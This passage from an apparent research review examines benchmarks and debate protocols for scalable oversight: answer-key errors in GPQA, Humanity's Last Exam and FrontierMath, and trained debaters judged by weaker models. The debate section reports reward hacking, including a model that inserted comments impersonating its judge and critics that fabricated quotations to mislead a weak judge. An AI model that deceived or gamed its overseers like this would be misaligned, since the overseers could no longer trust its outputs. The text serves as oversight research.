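The same reasoning applies to debates and consultancies with assigned roles. If a coin toss decides whether a model defends the right or wrong answer, models will defend about 99 answers that the key marks as false, and perhaps three or four of those will be true. This much noise is tolerable when comparing two protocols, and it is no reason to stop using Diamond.

Errors in the answer key hardly matter for some research. *Lie to Me* (2026) used all 198 Diamond questions to test whether models that use a hint planted in the prompt disclose this in their written reasoning. The result depends on what the model wrote about the hint, whether or not the key is correct.

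Rankings of models near the top of the scale are much more vulnerable to errors in the answer key, because the differences between the models may be smaller than the noise. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, about 5% of which are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original set and second from the top on a version revised by others.

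### Catching the errors of a model at 96%

An experimenter who wants judges to find a strong model's own mistakes can use only the questions where the model disagrees with the answer key. The table shows what share of these disagreements could be due to errors in the key if all seven doubtful questions were among them.

| Model | Disagreements with the key | Largest share that 7 bad keys could explain |
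|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 7% |
| o1 | 45 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 100% |

The true share could be much lower, since a model may match a wrong key by luck or by guessing the writer's intention, and some doubtful questions have correct keys. But when a key is wrong, strong models tend to agree on a different answer. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* found one key that was probably wrong, and it belonged to one of the two questions on which all seven models had agreed with one another.

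Let *h* be the share of disagreements in which the model is right and the key is wrong. As before, *t* is the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and *f* the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. The experimenter counts every rejected answer as a caught error, so

$$\text{measured catch rate} = (1-h)(1-f) + h\,(1-t)$$

If half of the answers that the key marks wrong are actually correct, a judge who catches 70% of real errors and wrongly rejects only 3% of correct answers will appear to catch 36.5% of errors, compared with 50% for a judge who tosses a coin. Where the key is wrong, the scoring rewards judges for rejecting correct answers and credits debaters with exposing a mistake when they persuade the judge to do so.

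Errors in the answer key also make it harder to compare methods. If debate raises the true catch rate from 50% to 70%, and judges wrongly reject 3% of correct answers either way, the measured rate rises from 26.5% to 36.5%. An experimenter would need about 340 disagreements per condition to detect that smaller rise, instead of 93 for the true one, and Diamond supplies only seven.

Diamond is no longer usable for scalable oversight experiments with the best models, because it has too few questions and its answer key contains errors. An experimenter could write thousands more questions of the same quality, but these would add errors in the answer key as fast as they exposed genuine model errors.

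Errors in an answer key do more damage when the judge is given the key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that looked for errors in other models' step-by-step solutions to physics problems. Seven such monitors flagged the same faulty solutions 66 percentage points less often when the true answer was replaced with the solution's own wrong conclusion, labelled as known to be correct. Their flagging rate was then 39 points lower than when no answer was supplied. A false answer that contradicted a sound solution raised flagging by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the monitor marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong.

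Those monitors were language models, and people may defer less. But several oversight experiments show participants the key. Bowman and colleagues revealed the recorded answer after every question, and anyone who trains a judge on a question set teaches the judge to match its key. A judge trained on bad questions could learn to invent flaws in good arguments.

### Repairing the key

The easiest repair is to drop the doubtful questions. This is safe if people chose them without knowing how the models had answered. If the questions were chosen because models disagreed with the answer key, dropping them also removes genuine model errors. For example, deleting every question on which GPT-6 Astra contradicts the key would give it a perfect score on the rest.

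If the answer keys for the six questions from Land and Bikel are wrong, the questions should be removed. If the keys are right, strong models have converged on the same tempting mistake, and these are the best questions in the set for testing whether a judge can resist a confident but mistaken system. Because the answer patterns look the same in both cases, Land and Bikel recommend using high scores on their measure to select questions for review, without relabelling any.

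Experts could review the contested questions again at modest cost. At the $100 an hour that Rein's team paid, having three experts spend two hours on each of 20 questions would cost $12,000, a tenth of the original budget. It may be harder to find the right specialists than to pay them. They should answer before they see the key or any model's answer, and their options should include "no single correct answer", because the question about the invented molecule doesn't have one.

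In the meantime, experimenters can report results with and without the doubtful questions, as *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* did. If both sets of results support the same conclusion, it doesn't depend on the disputed answers. But with only seven disagreements to study, the two sets could easily support opposite conclusions.

A model that can answer the questions correctly should usually disagree with known errors in the answer key, so one that matches them may have been trained on the key. Land and Bikel found a reward model, a system trained to score other models' answers, that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected in several sets of preference judgments, compared with 38% for similar models. They consider this consistent with contamination, or with tuning the model too closely to the benchmark. The same test on Diamond would have a very small sample of seven questions.

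### Letting strong models correct the key

As models overtake the experts, using them to identify wrong answers in the key becomes tempting, and it may work well for ranking older or weaker models. GPT-6 Astra can probably answer more of the chemistry questions in GPQA than most individual chemists, and where its answer differs from the key, it will often be right.

Oversight experiments are meant to test whether people can tell when a strong model is wrong, so changing the answer key wherever strong models agree on a different answer is circular. Any mistake the models share is then counted as correct, and judges are marked wrong for catching it and right for believing the models.

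Adding more models doesn't solve this, because they learn from much the same texts. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* warns that even when seven models agree on an answer that differs from the key, they may share a gap in knowledge or misread the question in the same way. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from their panel because it had also produced the labels they used for checking. The ranking of suspicious questions barely changed, but they acknowledge that this cannot rule out a bias common to the whole panel.

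Truong and colleagues divide the work differently. They use statistics on models' answers to flag questions that may be flawed, have a language model write a short justification for or against each flagged question, and leave the decision to experts. Up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. This method saves a lot of labour and is sensible for most benchmarks.

An expert who reads a model's argument against an answer in the key and decides whether to accept it is acting as the judge in a consultancy. If the model is persuasive but wrong, the expert may change a correct answer, and the corrected set will then contain the failure of supervision that the experiment was meant to detect. Using debate to correct the key causes the same problem if the experimenter then uses that key to test debate.

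The circularity is weaker when the experts commit to an answer first and the models that help with the key are not the ones under test. Yeadon and colleagues came close to this. Physicists checked 174 of the 237 solutions for errors. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237. The lead author then settled the disagreements without knowing which verdict was the physicists' and which the models'. The physicists and the models had agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of the solutions both had covered, but they had agreed on whether the reasoning contained an error in only 79.3%.

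Yeadon and colleagues barred both debating models from serving as monitors. However, the lead author accidentally consulted a third model, Fable 5, on about three disputed solutions before it became one of the monitors. Excluding Fable 5 did not change the main conclusion.

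## 2025 and 2026: harder questions and solutions with marked errors

The most direct replacement for GPQA Diamond would be a larger set of harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are the best-known candidates. Both were designed to measure what models can do, not to supply tasks for human supervisors, so an experimenter has to check again whether they meet the four conditions for a testbed.

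### Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 specialists. About 41% of the questions are mathematical, and the rest range from chemistry to classics. Only 24% are multiple-choice, and the others need a short exact answer, such as a number.

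Models get many of the set's questions wrong because contributors were told to submit only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, o1 8.0% and the later GPT-5 25.3%. The models were also confident in their wrong answers. Their stated confidence typically differed from their accuracy by 89 percentage points for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-5, so a judge could not find the errors by asking the model how sure it was. The set still distinguished between strong models in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis reported a 5-point gain from one model to the next.

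It is less clear that non-experts can't answer the questions. The organisers looked for questions that people could look up by comparing models with and without search tools. They examined each question that a model had answered correctly only with search, and removed those that were easy to look up. This check is much weaker than GPQA's trials with non-experts, so an experimenter would have to measure how well people with a search engine do on the set before using it for oversight.

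Some of the questions would also give a judge nothing to reason about. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and two debaters could do little more than assert different numbers. A question about a reaction in which heat closes a chain of atoms into rings suits debate better, because a debater can explain that the number of electrons taking part determines which way the ends of the chain turn, and the judge can count the electrons. An experimenter would need to select the questions that people can argue about.

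Errors in the answer key are a bigger problem. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. In each of two audits, students from leading American universities worked through a sample of 200 questions, and the organisers discussed suspected errors with them and the question writers. The final estimate was that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions. A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement on about 18% when several reviewers considered each question, and 25% when a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count as disagreement.

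Some of the disputed answers are probably right. Phan and colleagues mention cases where only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question, and answers that come from a contributor's own laboratory experience. But an answer that only its author can vouch for is a poor substitute for expert judgment in an oversight experiment.

The organisers required that every model fail a question, which probably raised the share of wrong answers in the answer key. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write such questions, and about 13,000 (roughly 19%) succeeded. If 3% of the attempted questions had a wrong recorded answer, the models would have failed nearly all of those, since passing would have meant making the same mistake as the writer. Questions with wrong answers would then make up about 16% of the 13,000. This calculation is rough, because some attempts may have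 been repeats and later review removed many questions.

In debates with assigned roles, an error rate of 15.4% would shrink a true 10-point advantage to between 6.9 and 8.5 points, depending on how often the option marked wrong is actually right. That is tolerable with 2,500 questions. The errors do more harm when judges have to catch a model's own mistakes. The table assumes that all the disputed keys are wrong and that the model never matches them.

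| Model's score | Disagreements with the key | Largest share that bad keys could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 25.3% (GPT-5) | 1,868 | 21% |
| 50% | 1,250 | 31% |
| 70% | 750 | 51% |
| 80% | 500 | 77% |

With the catch rates used earlier for Diamond (50% in consultancy, 70% in debate), a comparison needs about 340 disagreements per method when half of them are due to bad answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam could still supply that many for a model scoring 70%, but a model scoring 80% would require about 1,000 per method, twice as many disagreements as the whole set would contain. The set should therefore last longer than Diamond did, but it will stop being useful for comparing oversight methods well before models approach 100%.

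The organisers plan to keep updating a second version, HLE-Rolling, with corrections and new questions. The prize money for the original was $500,000, or $200 per question. Rein's team spent about the same on each GPQA question, but that also paid for testing the questions on experts and non-experts. Testing new questions this way would make them considerably more expensive.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath has fewer but harder questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes three tiers of problems ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and a fourth tier at research level. A typical problem takes a specialist in that branch of mathematics several hours, so a judge from another field would be very unlikely to solve it alone. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, which are hard to guess. To use a problem in a debate, an experimenter would have to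 supply a plausible wrong answer, perhaps from a model's failed attempt.

Searching the web can help, however. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved a Tier 4 problem no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. A judge might find the same preprint but not be able to understand it.

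In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The answer key had long looked reliable, because mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 needed correcting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* documents the new version of 12 June, which corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350.

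So the first estimate was too low by a factor of about eight, even though experts had re-examined problems to produce it. Reviewing a solution that takes hours to work out is evidently much less reliable than solving the problem from scratch.

The errors also change the meaning of earlier results. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) pooled well over a hundred runs of various models. The best single run had solved 29% of the problems in the first three tiers, and 57% had been solved at least once. The paper estimated that these models would not solve more than 70%, however many times they were run. It allowed 10% for errors in the benchmark and concluded that the remaining 20% of problems were probably beyond the models. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, only about two-thirds were sound, which is close to the estimated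 limit. Many of the problems that seemed too hard may have had wrong answers in the key.

The corrected set has 338 problems, but only 12 are public, so other researchers would need Epoch AI's cooperation to run an experiment on more than those 12. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has had access to most of the problems and solutions. This does not seem to have inflated its models' scores. In the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems available to OpenAI and 42% of those held out. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the available problems and 55% of those held out. Neither difference was statistically significant.

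FrontierMath may not stay hard for long. HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gives 50% as the best score when GPT-5.4 Pro was the leading model, and reports that Epoch AI expected saturation within a year or two. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, by henry (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. By this account, models have solved every problem in that tier at least once, though this doesn't mean that any model can solve all of them in one run.

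Epoch AI has since turned to problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Such a set will probably take longer to saturate, but it can't be used for sandwiching because no expert knows the answers.

### Solutions with marked errors

Recchia and colleagues built the five *FindTheFlaws* datasets mostly from existing questions, and added full solutions in which experts had marked the mistakes. The person or model being tested has to review a solution instead of choosing an answer.

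| Dataset | Subject | Where the flawed solutions come from | Usable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry, physics | Drafted by GPT-4, mostly rewritten by experts | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, physics, engineering, computer science, finance | GPT-4 inserted errors, which the researchers reviewed | 190 |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | 222 |
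| Python650 | Programming problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs and argued about the programs | 1,266 |
| CELS | Law, surgery, Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers | 372 |

Lojban is a constructed language with a strict grammar. Each Lojban question requires choosing which of two strings of words is grammatical. In CELS, at least two specialists reviewed every sentence of every argument separately, so its markings are much finer than those in the other sets.

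GPQA Diamond Plus is the closest thing to a repaired GPQA. Recchia and colleagues removed the seven questions their experts thought unreliable, leaving 191, each with one correct and one flawed solution. GPT-4 rewrote the question writer's explanation as numbered steps, then drafted a second solution that argued for a wrong answer. Twenty experts, 17 with a PhD in a relevant field, checked the correct solutions and tried to make the flawed ones more deceptive.

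The experts had to write errors so subtle that a non-expert would believe the solution, even with time to search the internet and use a calculator. Ideally, people with some training in the subject would believe it too. Each solution also needed a clear first error that other experts would place at the same step. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts and accepted the other 33. In 19 cases the team changed the answer options, most often because the expert could not build a good deceptive argument with the existing ones. This suggests that experiments with assigned roles on the original Diamond questions would include some wrong answers that are very hard to defend.

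These solutions ease the shortage of errors. The 191 flawed solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus remain available as models improve, while GPT-6 Astra's own answers provide at most seven errors. A test with real non-experts would show whether the solutions are as deceptive as the experts intended.

### Naming the error

Recchia and colleagues set two tasks: saying whether a solution is correct or flawed, and naming the error that the experts marked in a flawed solution.

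One of their examples from algebra shows the difference. The question concerns the rational numbers with the operation $a*b = a+b+3$ and asks whether they form a group. In a group, the way the operations are bracketed makes no difference, some neutral element leaves every other element unchanged, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the neutral element. The correct answer is yes. For bracketing,

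$$(a*b)*c = a+b+c+6 = a*(b*c)$$

The neutral element is −3, and the inverse of *a* is −6 − *a*. In the flawed solution, the second step is

$$(a*b)*c = a+b+c+6 \neq a+(b+c+3) = a+(b*c)$$

The last expression uses ordinary addition where it should use the new operation, so it omits a 3. The solution then correctly identifies −3 as the neutral element and −6 − *a* as the inverse, but concludes that the numbers do not form a group.

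A reviewer who believes that the neutral element must always be 0 will object to the third step, which is correct, and call the solution flawed. That verdict is right, but the reviewer has not found the actual error, the missing 3, and would also reject the correct solution. Someone who already knows that the answer is yes could reject the flawed solution from its last line alone, again without finding the error.

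This matters for debate because a debater could win by attacking the third step with a false but persuasive argument. If the experimenter recorded only the verdict, this would count as a success for debate, and training on verdicts would reward the debater for it. Marked errors let the experimenter distinguish a judge who has understood the real mistake from one who has fallen for an invented one. Recchia and colleagues want to use them to find out why debate gets worse on harder questions, if it does. Judges may find the arguments harder to follow, or debaters may use misleading arguments more often, and the experimenter couldn't tell which from accuracy alone.

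A correct verdict is also much easier to reach by luck. If a reviewer finds the real error in a share *k* of flawed solutions and tosses a coin over the others, then

$$\text{share of flawed solutions rejected} = k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

With *k* at 41%, the reviewer rejects about 70%. GPT-4o's results on GPQA Diamond Plus look much like this.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Correct solutions accepted | Error named |
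|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 54% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 66% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 38% | 53% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 56% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 58% | 65% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected nearly every flawed solution, but it also rejected 62% of the correct ones. It named the marked error in only about half of the flawed solutions, which means that much of its apparent success at catching errors came from a general tendency to reject solutions. GPT-4o balanced acceptances and rejections better than all but the two strongest models, but it often could not explain what was wrong.

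Python650 shows how often arguments for correct verdicts are flawed. GPT-4 wrote arguments for and against each program, and programmers checked them. Of the 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion about whether a program worked, 323 had problems. These flawed arguments are also very hard to criticise. In the later version of the paper, the best model found the marked problem in 40% of a selection of them, and a second programmer agreed with the first in only 26%.

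### Models overtake the experts here too

The conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, published in 2026, added o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. For verdicts, Recchia and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines two shares:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and *R* is the share of correct solutions that the reviewer accepts. On GPQA Diamond Plus, where half of the solutions are correct, a reviewer who accepted everything would score 0.67. The table compares the best model on each task with human experts.

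| Dataset | Verdict: best model | Verdict: experts | Error named: best model | Error named: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | not measured | 69% | not measured |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | not measured | 87% | not measured |
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Python650, programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | not measured | not measured |
| Python650, arguments | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
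| CELS, law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| CELS, surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| CELS, Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

In the first version, from March 2025, Lojban was the only subject in which every model was clearly worse than the human expert. The best verdict score among the models was 0.77, against the expert's 0.92, and the best model named 72% of the errors, against the expert's 87%. Recchia and colleagues therefore considered Lojban the only unsaturated part of the collection. The 16 April 2025 version of o3 then matched the expert on both tasks, while the other models remained well behind. The newest model in the published tests dates from May 2025, so current models may well do better on all the datasets.

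The human scores are only a rough standard, though. One person set the Lojban baseline, using 20 arguments. The medical baseline is especially weak because the clinicians who annotated those questions agreed with the exam's answer key only a little over half the time, and most had trained in Britain while the exam follows American practice. A panel of specialists would probably have done better than the individual clinicians in the table.

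As with other saturated sets, experimenters can still use these if the supervised model is weaker and the judge is a non-expert. GPQA Diamond Plus also left the best models some room to improve in 2025. The best one missed 31% of the marked errors, though part of that 31% comes from uncertainty about where the first error is.

Suppose a flawed solution to the bromopropanoic acid question begins by stating that the incoming group in such substitutions attacks from the side opposite the leaving group. The next step applies this rule to the hydroxyl group and ignores the ring. One chemist would mark the second step as the first error because the rule is standard textbook chemistry, while another would mark the first step because it presents the rule as if it were enough to determine the answer.

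To estimate how much such differences matter, Recchia and colleagues showed o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to find the first error. It agreed with the experts on 79% of the GPQA questions and 91% of the TheoremQA ones. Some of the disagreements must be o3's own mistakes, so the 21% disagreement on GPQA is not an estimate of the experts' error rate. But it is far more than the 3.5% of Diamond questions with doubtful answers, so the marked errors are less certain than the answers, even though they make the test more informative.

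A language model also did the grading, judging whether each description of an error was equivalent to the experts' description. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may favour certain styles of explanation. It was a Claude model, and Claude models were among those it graded. An oversight experiment with a few hundred judgments could avoid this problem by using human graders.

Most of the errors are artificial, which remains a limitation. An expert who sets out to deceive may make different mistakes from a model that errs unintentionally or one trained to win debates. Adversarial MedQA avoids this problem because GPT-4 made its errors while trying to answer correctly. But in 97 of its 319 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key, and Recchia and colleagues had to set those questions aside. Natural errors are closer to what supervisors will face, but experts have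 to find them and agree that they are errors, whereas planted errors are already on record.

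## 2025 and 2026: code, puzzles and games whose answers a program can check

All of these question sets depend on experts, and models have overtaken many of those experts. For some tasks, a program can check the answers instead, by running code on test inputs, comparing a completed grid with the solution, or counting the points in a game. These checks don't become less reliable as models improve, and they identify a model's natural mistakes without anyone having to look for them. Several groups therefore turned to such tasks in 2025 and 2026. Most used weaker language models as judges, despite doubts about whether these can stand in for people.

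### Code contests and grid puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the hardest tasks that a program could mark. Their paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, lists the sets they gave up on. On ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, HumanEval+ and the first version of ARC-AGI, their models already scored as high as the accuracy of the labels allowed. BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math had too many wrong labels. Automatic marking depends on good tests. A faulty program passes if no test covers an input on which it fails, and a correct program fails if the tests require something the task description doesn't mention.

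They first settled on two sets. CodeContests+ contains programming competition problems, with extra tests written by a language model to make the marking more reliable. They used 976 of the problems. ARC-AGI-2 contains abstract puzzles in which the solver works out an unstated rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. They used 120 of these puzzles and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the target grid exactly.

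In this version of debate, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is right. The judge sees the task and the solution, but not the tests or the target grid. The baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic.

Accuracy would overrate a judge who accepts every solution. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, that judge is too. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for accepting correct solutions and one for rejecting wrong ones. A judge who accepts every solution has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

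The table gives macro-F1 scores, including scores for judges who saw the solution but no speeches. The mathematics rows come from a June 2026 update and cover more than 700 competition problems.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
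| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
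| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The 7-point gain came from repeating the first code pairing with a simpler judge prompt, which halved the original 14-point gain. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, they accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than under consultancy and rejected about as many correct ones.

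Consultancy is a weak baseline in the mathematics rows because the proposer's speeches lowered every judge's score. The gpt-oss judge did as well when it saw only the solution as it did after a debate, so its apparent gain from debate arose only because consultancy had lowered its score. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate clearly helped in the first three rows of the table and raised the larger Qwen models' mathematics scores by 5 points. On code, all the judges could also solve more than half of the problems alone, so only the puzzles had a large gap between judge and debater.

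In the discussion below the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments questioned the use of F1, which favours judges who accept and reject about equally often. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts 50% of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one who accepts 90% at random has 0.40, though neither can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Since consultancy makes judges more agreeable, debate could score higher than consultancy without improving anyone's judgment.

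Elasky and colleagues answered with another measure, Youden's *J*:

$$J = t - f$$

*t* and *f* are again the judge's chances of accepting a right and a wrong answer. *J* is zero for any judge who guesses, however often that judge says yes. Debate still beat consultancy significantly on *J* in five of the eight rows, so the judges had become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

### When a critic helps

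Elasky and colleagues think that debate works only when the critic classifies solutions better than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge checks the critic's claims. On code, the critic was 0.7 points better than such a judge with the smaller Qwen models and slightly worse with gpt-oss, and debate failed with both. Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this did not predict where debate would help.

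The failing judges also did less of their own checking when there was a critic. gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead. The judges in the successful pairings did their own checking in 78–100% of reviewed cases. Five pairings are too few to separate the two parts of the condition from each other or from general ability, and Elasky and colleagues treat the condition as a hypothesis.

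Even the successful judges may have been deferring to the critic, since their scores came within 3 points of the critic's. In the June update, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it gets right) for the larger Qwen pairing was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to fail on harder questions, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the time the judge was probably accepting the critic's verdict without checking it, although they had told it to verify the solution itself.

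If so, debate mainly led the judge to trust a better-informed critic instead of the proposer. That is safe only if the critic is honest, and nothing in this experiment pushed it to be dishonest, because it was always free to agree with the proposer. The researcher who questioned the F1 scores called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight research needs adversarial tests. The results are good evidence that a second opinion helps a weak judge, but they provide little evidence about whether debate protects a judge from deception.

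Speeches after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. Judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. Arnesen and colleagues had also found that single-round debates did as well as longer ones on QuALITY.

ARC-AGI-2 stayed hard for only a short time. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate meant about 45 wrong solutions on the 120 puzzles. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, which meant only five wrong solutions. Automatic marking removes the need to find experts, but it doesn't slow saturation.

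### Training against a weaker judge

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may do badly once a model is rewarded for convincing it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using mathematics problems like those of the AIME, an American school competition. RLAIF is RLHF with a language model in place of the human raters, and reward hacking means earning high rewards by exploiting the rater's mistakes. A program could check each final answer against the recorded one.

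The trained model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution as "Alice" and criticised it as "Bob". The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. It voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share *r* of votes in favour of the answer, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

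When Alice trained alone, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, accuracy peaked later and stayed near its peak.

The researchers did not use the recorded answers to train either version, but they trained a third model directly on them to see what was achievable. Peak accuracy was 72.6% for Alice alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the recorded answers. Debate therefore recovered

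$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The gain itself is only two points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy lasted, because on tasks without an answer key nobody could tell when to stop the training.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. Reward hacking then happened faster. Letting Alice reply to Bob offset much of this and brought accuracy nearly to the level of debate with the normal judge, where the reply had not helped. This suggests that rebuttals may look useless in other experiments partly because the judges are strong enough not to need them.

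The players' arguments were less encouraging. Against the weakened judge, Bob often made up quotations and put false claims in capital letters, and Alice answered in the same style. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the paper of the same name, compare the ideal Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They do not mind if Bob lies, because they would keep only Alice's first answer after training. But without a limit on the length of his critiques, Bob fooled the judge so often that accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him little room to explain a subtle mistake.

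In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob on the recorded answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. This suggests that the judge was the limiting factor, as in 2024.

The choice of problems also affected these results. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports the training run in which the critic learned to condemn everything. The model in that run could already solve most of the problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the run's researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In the run's longer debates, the critic also learned to approve of a solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

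*Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates such training with less compute, by generating up to 20 solutions to a programming problem and keeping the one the judge rates highest. Without a critic, selecting from more solutions produced ones that won more often but were correct less often. A round of criticism removed this effect. But the test used only 10 problems, and the small gains from also selecting better critiques were not statistically significant.

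### A score for honesty

On a set where the model is nearly always right, a judge who copies its answers scores better than one who supervises it well. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make the same objection to measuring oversight by judges' accuracy. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their agent score difference (ASD) is

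$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

The experimenter runs the method twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. The probability the judge gives to the answer the AI argues for is $p_{\text{true}}$ in the first run and $p_{\text{false}}$ in the second. These need not add up to 1, because the judge hears different arguments in each run. If a judge believes the honest AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29.

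A judge who believes whatever the AI argues has an ASD of zero, however accurate the AI is. The judge who accepts 97% of right answers and only 30% of wrong ones has an ASD of log(0.97/0.30), or about 1.17, if these rates stand in for the judge's probabilities. ASD therefore ranks this judge, the better supervisor, above one who copies the model, even though this judge was slightly less accurate with GPT-6 Astra.

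Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some debaters and consultants had a calculator, but the judge did not. To avoid infinite values, they replaced the logarithm with a scoring rule that keeps the ASD between −2 and 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the unaided judge 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. Judges who read a single argument without asking questions scored 1.23, far better than those who could question a consultant, so the conversation seems to have made judges easier to manipulate.

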